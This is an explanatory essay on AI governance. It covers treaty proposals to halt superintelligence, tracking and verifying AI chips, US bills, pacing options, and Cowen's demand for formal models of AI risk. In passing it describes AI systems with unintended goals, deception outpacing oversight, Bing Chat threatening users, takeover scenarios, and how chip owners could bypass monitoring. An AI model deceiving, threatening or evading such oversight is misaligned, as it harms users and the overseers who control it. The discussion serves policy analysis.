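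Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous models under the compute limits. The ban would cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. It would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such work, but research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They cite an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen came up with it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

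If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The plan's summary doesn't mention the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed, but it cites past cases of countries intervening to stop violations of arms-control agreements.

### The costs its drafters accept

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, risking leaks of secrets to foreign inspectors, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They do not quantify these drawbacks, and they judge the treaty worthwhile because they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

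Scher and colleagues respond to the concern about abuse of power by arguing that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious argument against an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that a halt is the best remedy. Stricter public oversight of the leading companies would address the same danger, though they would say that no regulator knows how to make a superintelligence safe either.

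The halt could last decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are. They say that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which are also part of several milder plans that legislators have already taken up.

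### Reports from developers and cloud companies

Under the mildest schemes, companies could train whatever they liked as long as the government knew about it. The United States nearly had such a system. President Biden's order required AI developers and the owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made those reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

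Other jurisdictions still use compute thresholds. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* from GovAI, a British research centre, EU law places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California combines a compute threshold with a revenue test to decide which developers must publish safety information.

A government can also get information from cloud companies, whose billing records show what each customer used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these companies keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing, protect models from theft and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. A government would learn a good deal about OpenAI and Anthropic this way, because they rent most of their computing. It would learn much less about Google or Meta,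 which own enormous data centres, so it would need direct reports from them too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models while renting chips to competitors, so someone independent would have to check their reports.

### Tracking exported chips

A location check that times a chip's reply works only if no other computer can answer in the chip's place. The server therefore sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. If a server in Singapore gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, because a signal couldn't travel the roughly 2,600 kilometres there and back in that time. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the signal may have taken a roundabout route. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around the server, so checks from several servers narrow its location to the area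 where their circles overlap.

Until recently the industry disputed whether this would work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

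Nvidia's conduct has since supported Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 it began to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to install tracking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Its Fleet Intelligence system uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably about 1% or less of the world's AI chips. The software depends on the customer's cooperation, and a smuggler won't install it. In practice, the system would give officials a list of chips that had stopped reporting, and someone would still have to look for them.

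The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In December, party leaders added the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. One of the other two would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Congress was on course to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

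The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters and critics suggest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists legal attestations among the possible mechanisms, along with on-site audits and location trackers. An attestation is a signed statement, which helps in prosecuting a company that lies but won't locate a chip. The bill's sponsor, Huizenga, offered a version for this year's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which has the Commerce Department begin by studying which mechanisms would work.

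The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes what exporters would pay to install and run the mechanisms. The office didn't need to estimate that cost because companies already need a licence to export these chips, and it doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate on them.

Even a perfect version of the Act would fall far short of what the treaty requires, because it applies only to exported chips and American companies train most of their leading models in the United States.

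### Proving what a chip is doing

A government that knows where a chip is may still not know whether it is training a model or recommending films. One way to find out is attestation, in which a protected part of the chip takes a digital fingerprint of the running software and signs it. An inspector can then compare the fingerprint with those of approved programs. Some AI chips already support attestation. But the same training program can produce a translation tool or a dangerous model, depending on the data and the amount of compute, so inspectors would also need records of both.

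Tampering is the larger problem. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and that owners could refuse to update the chips' software. They cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms good enough to use against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Adding the mechanisms to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, Scher and colleagues would rely on on-site inspectors.

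Another approach does not rely on trusted chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which countries that distrust each other attach taps to the network cables and analyse the traffic, with separate defences against cheating and against leaks of secret data. Such systems are still being tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article that promotes this kind of research, reports that the start-up Lucid Computing has put verification equipment on racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and that the team will publish both its failures and its successes. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative call themselves "cautious optimists" and think that, with investment, verification could expand drastically within a few years.

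Manufacturers can also build limits into the hardware. The simplest is a fixed cap on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them, using three times the compute that the draft treaty would allow, so a cap meant to prevent such training would have to be much tighter. A more ambitious limit would make the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new digital licence. The treaty lists remote deactivation among the methods that inspectors might one day use, but Nvidia has publicly rejected this kind of switch.

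### Senator Warner's bills

Senator Mark Warner wants the government to examine the models themselves. On 21 July 2026 he proposed a package that includes the Secure AI Act (S.5061), under which developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and everything else needed to run it. Whether a model is covered depends on what it can do, or could do after modification, in areas that pose serious risks to national security or public safety, so the bill avoids having to choose a FLOP threshold. A board at the government's standards institute would design the tests.

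King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the package, explains that the NSA could offer guidance but couldn't block a release or order changes. The bill also has no provision for tests that take longer than 21 days. A company that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale without the agency's guidance. For a company that takes in $55 million a day, the minimum fine would be about 0.2% of revenue.

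This would give the government more than the existing arrangement, in which companies may volunteer their models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. But a developer could still train a model and use it internally for months before the 21 days began, which is the timing problem that worries Scher and colleagues.

Warner's other relevant bill (S.5054) would make data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more report their electricity, water and back-up power, and the government would publish the reports. A 25-megawatt site could run up to about 37,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 670 watts each, the average implied by The Decoder's figures. That is more than 2,000 times the treaty's limit. The bill applies whether or not a site runs AI, and the reports wouldn't list chips or what they were used for. They would still help anyone trying to find large clusters, since power use is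 one of the signs Scher and colleagues would look for. King & Spalding thought the package unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

### Slowing development inside the United States

One can support preparing for a slowdown in AI research without wanting one now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute wants Washington to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and in the same recommendations it asks Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America.

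The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts of AI development, wants to go further. That month it called for a delay of superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports. In August it set out what the United States could do by itself, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a post that its authors call tentative. It offers four options:

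1. Companies temporarily stop improving their models. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. Companies use only older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research.
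4. Outside assessors estimate the risk that each company is creating, and the government sets a maximum, for instance a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe each month.

The second option depends on distinguishing safety research from research that makes models more powerful, which is often impossible because the same experiment can do both. The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by making companies publish the results and most of the code from the 25% of compute. A company could still use that compute to improve its models, but its competitors could use the published work too. Companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the group would start at about 5% and raise the share if the rule worked.

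Auditors with the same access as employees would check how each company used its compute. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by AI, since otherwise they could disguise research as customer service. This would not require a worldwide search for chips, because the auditors would work inside a few already known companies. The group believes the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation.

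The drawback is that China isn't bound. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It thinks a year of careful work would be worthwhile, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up. This assumes that officials could measure the gap accurately and that companies could restart quickly.

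The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Scher and colleagues about timing. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before models become dangerous, while the group cares most about slowing down late, when models are good enough to help with safety research and mistakes are more dangerous. It confidently supports aggressive limits once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts in August put that point between 2027 and 2030. The members were divided on whether to impose such limits immediately, though all of them supported a moderate trial. Stopping early gives up AI's help with safety research if early general-purpose AI can be trusted to do it, but if it can't, as Scher and colleagues fear, waiting gives up the safest time to stop.

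The group considers a risk ceiling the best option in principle, because it would reward a company for making its models safer as well as for going slowly. In its example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% with no slowdown and about 40% under the ceiling. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach 40% in about 17 months. The group admits that 40% is an enormous risk to permit, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aviation regulators can test parts and study past accidents, but the assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and companies would press them for low estimates.

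## The objection that nobody has modelled the risk

The AI Futures Project would like governments to set a ceiling on risk, which requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has argued since 2023 that people who fear such a catastrophe have never properly modelled it.

### What Cowen asked for

In April 2023 Cowen asked the chatbot GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can). He wanted a paper that used a formal model, or at least a calibration (fitting a model's numbers to the real world), to show that the risk was fairly high. GPT-4 suggested a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which has no calibration, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which no journal refereed. In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for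 itself*, Cowen concluded that no such paper existed. A chatbot's failure to find a paper is weak evidence, but he had also asked many people who ought to know, and none could name one. He added that he had never seen Scott Alexander or Zvi Mowshowitz, two bloggers who write at length about AI risk, point to one either.

Cowen suggested that people worried about AI risk write a paper, send it to *Nature* or *Science* and, if it was rejected, post it online with the referees' reports. He argued that if the chance of disaster was 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to show in a model how the pieces fit together. He asked young readers what they would infer if such a model were missing in any other field. But he wrote that "none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong".

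A month later, in the Bloomberg column *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, Cowen (2023) turned from the risk to the policy. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to today's neural networks, had just left Google to warn about AI. Cowen answered that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on what it will do to society. He had heard no systematic cost-benefit analysis of AI progress. He wrote that a proper one would count the diseases AI might cure and the other disasters it might prevent, such as an asteroid strike, along with the dangers of pausing. He feared a repeat of the Covid response, in which he thought public-health experts dominated decisions and the country suffered far more economic damage than necessary.

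That May, Cowen also appeared on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, where he said that in 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, transcribes the passage ("X-risk" means existential risk). Cowen contrasted AI with Covid and climate change, where anyone can look at a model's assumptions and test it against data. According to the episode's description, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, people worried about AI are also too willing to "reduce freedom and empower the state".

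Neither the April post nor the column mentions chip tracking or shutdown orders. The column argues against a pause in AI research, so anyone who uses Cowen's objection against the milder powers is extending it. Set out in steps, the extended argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has published a formal model showing that the risk from AI is high.
2. If the risk were high, somebody would probably have published one by now, so the gap is evidence that the risk is lower than the worriers think.
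3. A government shouldn't coerce people before it has weighed the costs and benefits, and it can't weigh them without a model of the risk.
4. Governments should therefore not impose coercive controls on AI for now.

Cowen never puts the third step this strongly. That step doesn't depend on the second, because someone could think the lack of a model is no evidence either way about how dangerous AI is and still want a model before officials start closing data centres.

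### Whether a model exists

Whether Cowen was right that no model existed depends on what counts as one. One forum user built a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with what people intend, then rapidly get worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee them. The user sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not evidence. That seems fair, because anyone can make a simulation end badly by choosing the right assumptions.

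A more serious candidate is MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), a project that divides a catastrophe into causal steps: developers build an AI system that can plan and act strategically, the system turns out to have goals they did not intend, it does damage once they deploy it, and nobody can undo the damage. Each step has a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone gives the four steps the invented probabilities 80%, 40%, 50% and 25%. Multiplying these gives a total risk of 4%. A critic who thinks unintended goals are less likely, and puts the second step at 10%, gets 1%. The two can see that they disagree about the second step, but they cannot tell from the arithmetic who is right.

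Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a danger look smaller than it is, because the calculation covers only one route to disaster and any other routes would add to the risk. A reader of the forum post made a similar complaint about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, which also requires every step in a chain to happen.

Defenders of MTAIR say no other field meets the standard Cowen seems to want. Epidemic models had equations for how a virus spreads, but relied on much less reliable guesses about how the public would behave. Nobody has an equation for whether the United States and China will fight over Taiwan, so governments run war games and ask experts. On this view, a good model of AI risk would use mathematics for the technical steps and expert judgement for the political ones.

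Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common among people who know the technology, but it doesn't show how they arrived at their numbers, and Cowen's column had already questioned whether such people are the right experts. An economist might reply that collecting experts' probabilities isn't modelling, which would mean starting with what AI companies, regulators and thieves want, and working out what they would do.

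Economists have published formal models of the risk since 2023, so the claim that none exists is no longer true. But Cowen originally asked for a model that shows the risk to be high, and a model that takes the risk as an input can't do that.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, together with the forecasting models behind it. That June a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed criticism of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

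The forecast uses the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years, however short it was at the start. The forecast also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which shortens the time further. When titotal set the starting horizon at fifteen nanoseconds, the forecast still gave a 5.8% chance that AI would outperform human coders within the year.

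The forecasters had given this curve a probability of about 40%. Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) reports that titotal also found that a simple three-parameter curve fitted the historical data equally well and gave drastically different predictions. This problem is more serious than the fifteen-nanosecond result, which the forecasters could repair by switching on the acceleration only at longer horizons. If several curves fit the past equally well, the data can't determine which one to extend.

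Cowen wrote that the episode vindicated his call for "traditional peer review and formal modeling". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, replied that peer review had just happened, since the forecasters had published their model and code and a capable critic had found mistakes. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, had checked the critique for errors and was revising the model. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median estimate back to 2028 because of events since publication. According to titotal, the revised model met some of the objections but not most.

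Public criticism worked here, but partly by luck. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast, and examined it only after it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. In journal review, referees would have read the forecast before those viewers heard about it, and an independent editor would have decided whether the forecasters' answers were good enough. Few readers can assess the forecast themselves. The blogger dynomight, in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, estimated that it would take at least a couple of weeks to form an opinion worth caring about. But journals are slow, and a forecast about the next two years loses much of its use if review takes one of them. The forecasters could have avoided most of this trade-off by paying independent reviewers to spend a month on the model before its release.

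Later data support part of the forecast. In November 2026 METR, the evaluator whose measurements *AI 2027* relied on, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the long-run average of about seven months it had reported in early 2025. Progress may be continuing to accelerate, as *AI 2027* assumed, or it may have moved once to a faster steady rate, a possibility titotal had raised.

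The model that titotal and Mowshowitz were arguing about forecasts when AI will become very capable. Even a flawless version would not have answered Cowen's 2023 request, because estimating how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe would require a separate model.

### What a missing model shows

The absence of a model is evidence against a high risk only to the extent that a high risk would have led somebody to produce one. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of a high risk at 30%. If there would probably be no model either way, say with a 60% chance if the risk is high and 90% if it is low, then learning that there is none should lower the reader's estimate to about 22%. If a high risk would almost certainly have led to a model, leaving only a 10% chance of there being none instead of 60%, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

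Cowen has reasons to prefer the second version. The people worried about AI include many with mathematical training who believe the future of the world is at stake, and some had been working on the problem for 20 years. He noted that Alexander and Mowshowitz cite large numbers of refereed models when they write about other fields.

A real danger can be impossible to model in advance, as one counter-argument illustrates with an analogy from evolution. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built a model, tested against data, showing that the descendants of chimpanzee-like apes would endanger the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed an ape in a fight, and there was no trend of sloth deaths to extrapolate. An observer could have predicted the danger only by speculating that apes would invent weapons. But the observer could have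 made equally speculative predictions about almost any other animal, and nearly all of them would have been wrong.

Parts of the risk from AI are easier to model than the sloths' future. Many people who worry about AI expect it to improve itself, and the danger depends heavily on how much each improvement helps with the next. In a video game where mining machines dig up the materials for more mining machines, the number of machines grows exponentially until they cover the ore. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also rebuild itself in a more efficient form, but the gains soon run out. Both are self-improving in a loose sense. Someone who says that AI will take off like the mining machines is claiming that its abilities will grow along a particular curve, and Cowen is right that they should be able to draw that curve and defend it.

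Another of Cowen's arguments undermines this one. In another post in 2023, he wrote that nobody can predict the results of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. If nobody can foresee such things, nobody could have built a sound model of the risk even if the risk were high, so the lack of a model is almost no evidence about how great the danger is.

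Alexander attacked that post in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He wrote that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, and that would be no reason to relax.

Alexander then considered ways to defend Cowen's argument. One is that none of humanity's hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone. Alexander replied that each time a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor, which would put the base rate near 100%. His version of prehistory is doubtful, since a species can also disappear by evolving into the next one, but his point was that people can choose whichever comparison suits them. Another defence is to count scenarios, so that if extinction is one of 100 possible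 futures, its probability is 1%. This fails because anyone can change the answer by splitting one scenario into ten.

Alexander's own rule has the same weakness. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Applied to the starship, this gives 50% each to the aliens killing everyone, only wanting to study us and only wanting to buy uranium, although at most one of these can be true. Alexander refuted the claim that uncertainty makes AI safe, but he did not derive his own estimate, a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, from a published model, so Cowen could still ask him where it comes from.

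Cowen's demand for a model applies most strongly to people who are confident of disaster, because they claim to know how it would happen. It applies less to someone who puts the risk at 10% on the grounds that nobody understands these systems well enough to justify a lower figure. Scher and colleagues want a halt at that level of risk, and they argue both from how a disaster would happen and from how poorly the systems are understood.

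### Governing without a model

Even if nobody can model the risk, a government still has to decide what to do. As Mowshowitz put it, "you don't get to punt the decisions". Leaving AI alone is also a decision, and it too rests on a forecast.

Cowen's forecast is no better modelled than the forecasts of people who worry about AI. He says in the Bloomberg column that it rests on prior beliefs: decentralised societies are fairly robust, the world has survived earlier technological upheavals, nations will always compete, and intellectuals too easily talk themselves into doom. He also suggests that AI systems may keep one another in check, as human institutions do, but admits that analyses of this are "not very far along, much less tested against data". People who oppose controls because they expect those checks to work are therefore also relying on a claim that nobody has modelled.

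Still, the two sides don't have quite the same burden of proof. When officials switch off a service or seize someone's chips, they use state power against people who may have done nothing wrong. Many people think this needs a justification that leaving them alone does not, and Montana's right-to-compute law is built on that view. Supporters of the precautionary principle would put more of the burden on the companies that create the danger.

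Each side draws a lesson from Covid. Epidemiologists had plenty of models, yet Cowen thinks policy went badly, because a forecast of infections doesn't include the harm of closing schools. So even a good risk model would not be enough to justify a shutdown power. Alexander draws the opposite lesson from the start of the pandemic, when doctors found no studies of whether the new virus spread between humans, told people there was "no evidence" that it did, and resisted quarantines. The virus had already spread by the time the evidence arrived.

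How much modelling a government should do before acting depends on the action. A rule that makes companies report serious incidents is cheap and easy to repeal, and it would produce some of the data that Cowen says the field lacks. It would be odd to require a tested model before collecting the data needed to test it. The objection is much stronger against the draft treaty, whose ban could last decades at an unknown cost. Lieu's shutdown power falls between the two, because a short suspension of one model might cost little, but an order would have no expiry date.

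### A test in the markets

Cowen has also challenged people who fear extinction from AI to invest accordingly. In one version, he says they should be "short the market", which means holding positions that pay off when share prices fall. When people answer that they don't want to gamble, he replies that shorting would be a hedge for someone with their views. But the hedge is useful only if prices fall far enough ahead of the catastrophe for the investor to spend the money.

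By September 2026 he was asking people worried about AI for forecasts that investors could act on, according to *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, answered that the investment advice he gets from such people is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply. They believe AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters far more to an investor. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view is so hard to distinguish from optimism in market terms.

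Cowen (2026) responded in *Wednesday assorted links* by linking to a reply to Yglesias about bonds. According to the reply, interest rates would soar if the future were all or nothing, because nobody would lend at 5% when the likely outcomes were that the borrower never repaid or that share prices shot up.

Interest rates are a better test than share prices, because fear of extinction and hope of rapid growth should both push them up. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be rich. Suppose savers would normally accept 3% a year. If they came to expect a 50% chance of extinction within five years, a risk of about 13% a year, they would want roughly 18%. But if they expected a 10% chance spread over 15 years, they would want only about 0.7 percentage points more than usual, and a change in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide that.

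Moderate interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors expect neither doom nor an explosion of wealth in the next few years. They provide very little evidence about whether there is a 10% chance of extinction over a longer period. Investors can also be wrong, particularly about an event with no precedent.

### Cowen's position in 2026

In 2026 Cowen signed a statement that might look like a change of mind. Hundreds of economists signed it, including Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. According to a Cato Institute podcast, the signatories agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that it could bring great wealth but also large-scale job displacement, and that economists and policymakers must act now to understand it and build "incentives, guardrails and institutions" that steer it.

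The economist John Cochrane objected on the podcast that anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He said nobody had identified such a failure beyond "it could do something". This is a reasonable complaint about job losses, but the market failure is easy to describe in the case of extinction. A company that takes a small risk of killing everyone collects the profits, while the rest of the world bears most of the danger and no court could award damages afterwards. It is much harder to say how large the failure is, which is Cowen's original question.

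Cochrane is less hopeful than Cowen that modelling would help. Cowen cited climate change as a field with models that people could inspect. Cochrane called research on the long-run economic effects of climate change "extraordinarily low quality", because it is so hard to know what will happen in 100 years, and he expects economists to do no better with a completely new technology. If he is right, a government that waits for a convincing model of AI risk may never get one. Cochrane is content with that, because he would deal with problems as they appear, as regulators did with aeroplanes.

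The statement is about the economy and commits Cowen to very little on catastrophic risk. He already expected large changes, having written in 2023 that AI would overturn most people's "apple carts". He also did not endorse a forecast of lasting unemployment. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling a conference in May that AI would change most jobs but "will not bring mass unemployment", which is compatible with many people having to find new work.

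Cowen has hardly changed his view of government controls since 2023, when he objected that a pause would achieve very little. In March 2026 he published a column in The Free Press called *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. According to its summary, America's enemies won't put brakes on AI even if the US government does. That summer a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered, "Not much."

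In October Tyler Cowen defended light regulation, arguing that much of the American economy ends up overregulated once rules arrive. Overregulation, he wrote, "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) notes that he offered no data for this and did not define how much oversight would be too much. His forecast has no model behind it, and it assumes that society will have decades to correct a mistake, which people who fear extinction dispute.

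## Acting before the evidence is in, or building resilience instead

People who favour early controls on AI reason that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, whereas extinction is irreversible. Their opponents fear that officials will commit a country to an expensive rule against a danger they have misunderstood. The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

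One answer is precaution, which means restricting a technology before anyone can prove it will cause a catastrophe. Another is resilience, which means leaving the technology mostly alone and strengthening whatever it might damage, such as hospital computers and power grids.

### What the precautionary principle requires

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known wording of the precautionary principle. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". It doesn't tell a government which measures to take, and it covers only the environment.

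*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the principle now reaches much further. Treaties on chemicals, food safety and biotechnology have adopted it, and the paper argues that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. Courts haven't gone that far. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general international law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2024 that states must apply the principle to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but that is still an environmental case.

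Lawyers also disagree about what the principle does. The weakest version permits governments to act. A country that restricted AI could cite it if a trading partner complained, since WTO judges have accepted that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A stronger version requires states to act. The most demanding version, which Druzin and colleagues favour for AI, makes developers prove that a product is safe before they sell it. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof this way in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so this version would amount to a ban on the most advanced systems.

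A cost-effectiveness analysis identifies the cheapest way to reach a goal, but not whether the goal is worth the money. The town with the river wall could use one to find the cheapest way of cutting its average flood loss to $200,000 a year. It would need a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether that reduction was worth paying for. Because Principle 15 refers only to "cost-effective" measures, it doesn't require the analysis that Cowen wants, though it does exclude some policies. A worldwide search for chips wouldn't be cost-effective if inspecting a few dozen companies would reduce the danger just as much for less money.

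The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has influenced many critics of precaution, objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation carries risks too. A ban on advanced AI meant to prevent a disaster might also prevent the development of a vaccine. But when nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety, as long as regulators choose the least costly means. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Druzin and colleagues reasonably point out that people who quote Sunstein against AI regulation tend to leave it out.

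Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends a similar rule called "maximin", under which a government picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome without regulation is extinction and the worst with it is slower growth, maximin favours regulation even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion. To avoid that absurd result, Tokson applies the rule only to "nontrivial" risks. But someone then has to judge whether a risk is trivial, which requires the probability estimate that maximin was supposed to replace.

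Tokson thinks a rough estimate is possible. He splits the path to extinction into steps that have partial precedents: AI systems that already beat people at narrow tasks, systems that pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and species that humans have wiped out. These precedents make it hard to defend a risk of zero, but they are much too imprecise to show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 20%.

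The maximin argument also works only if regulation improves the worst case. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that it would, because they think research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If extinction is possible with or without regulation, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, and the decision again depends on probabilities.

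### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that much of it will never appear unless governments demand it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have reasons not to put problems in writing. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit.

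A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues divide rules into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how the developer does it, or require the developer to disclose something, as nutrition labels do. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the government needs the information these rules would produce.

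They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Developers would also have to record how much compute they use, who provides it and where it is. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that make developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

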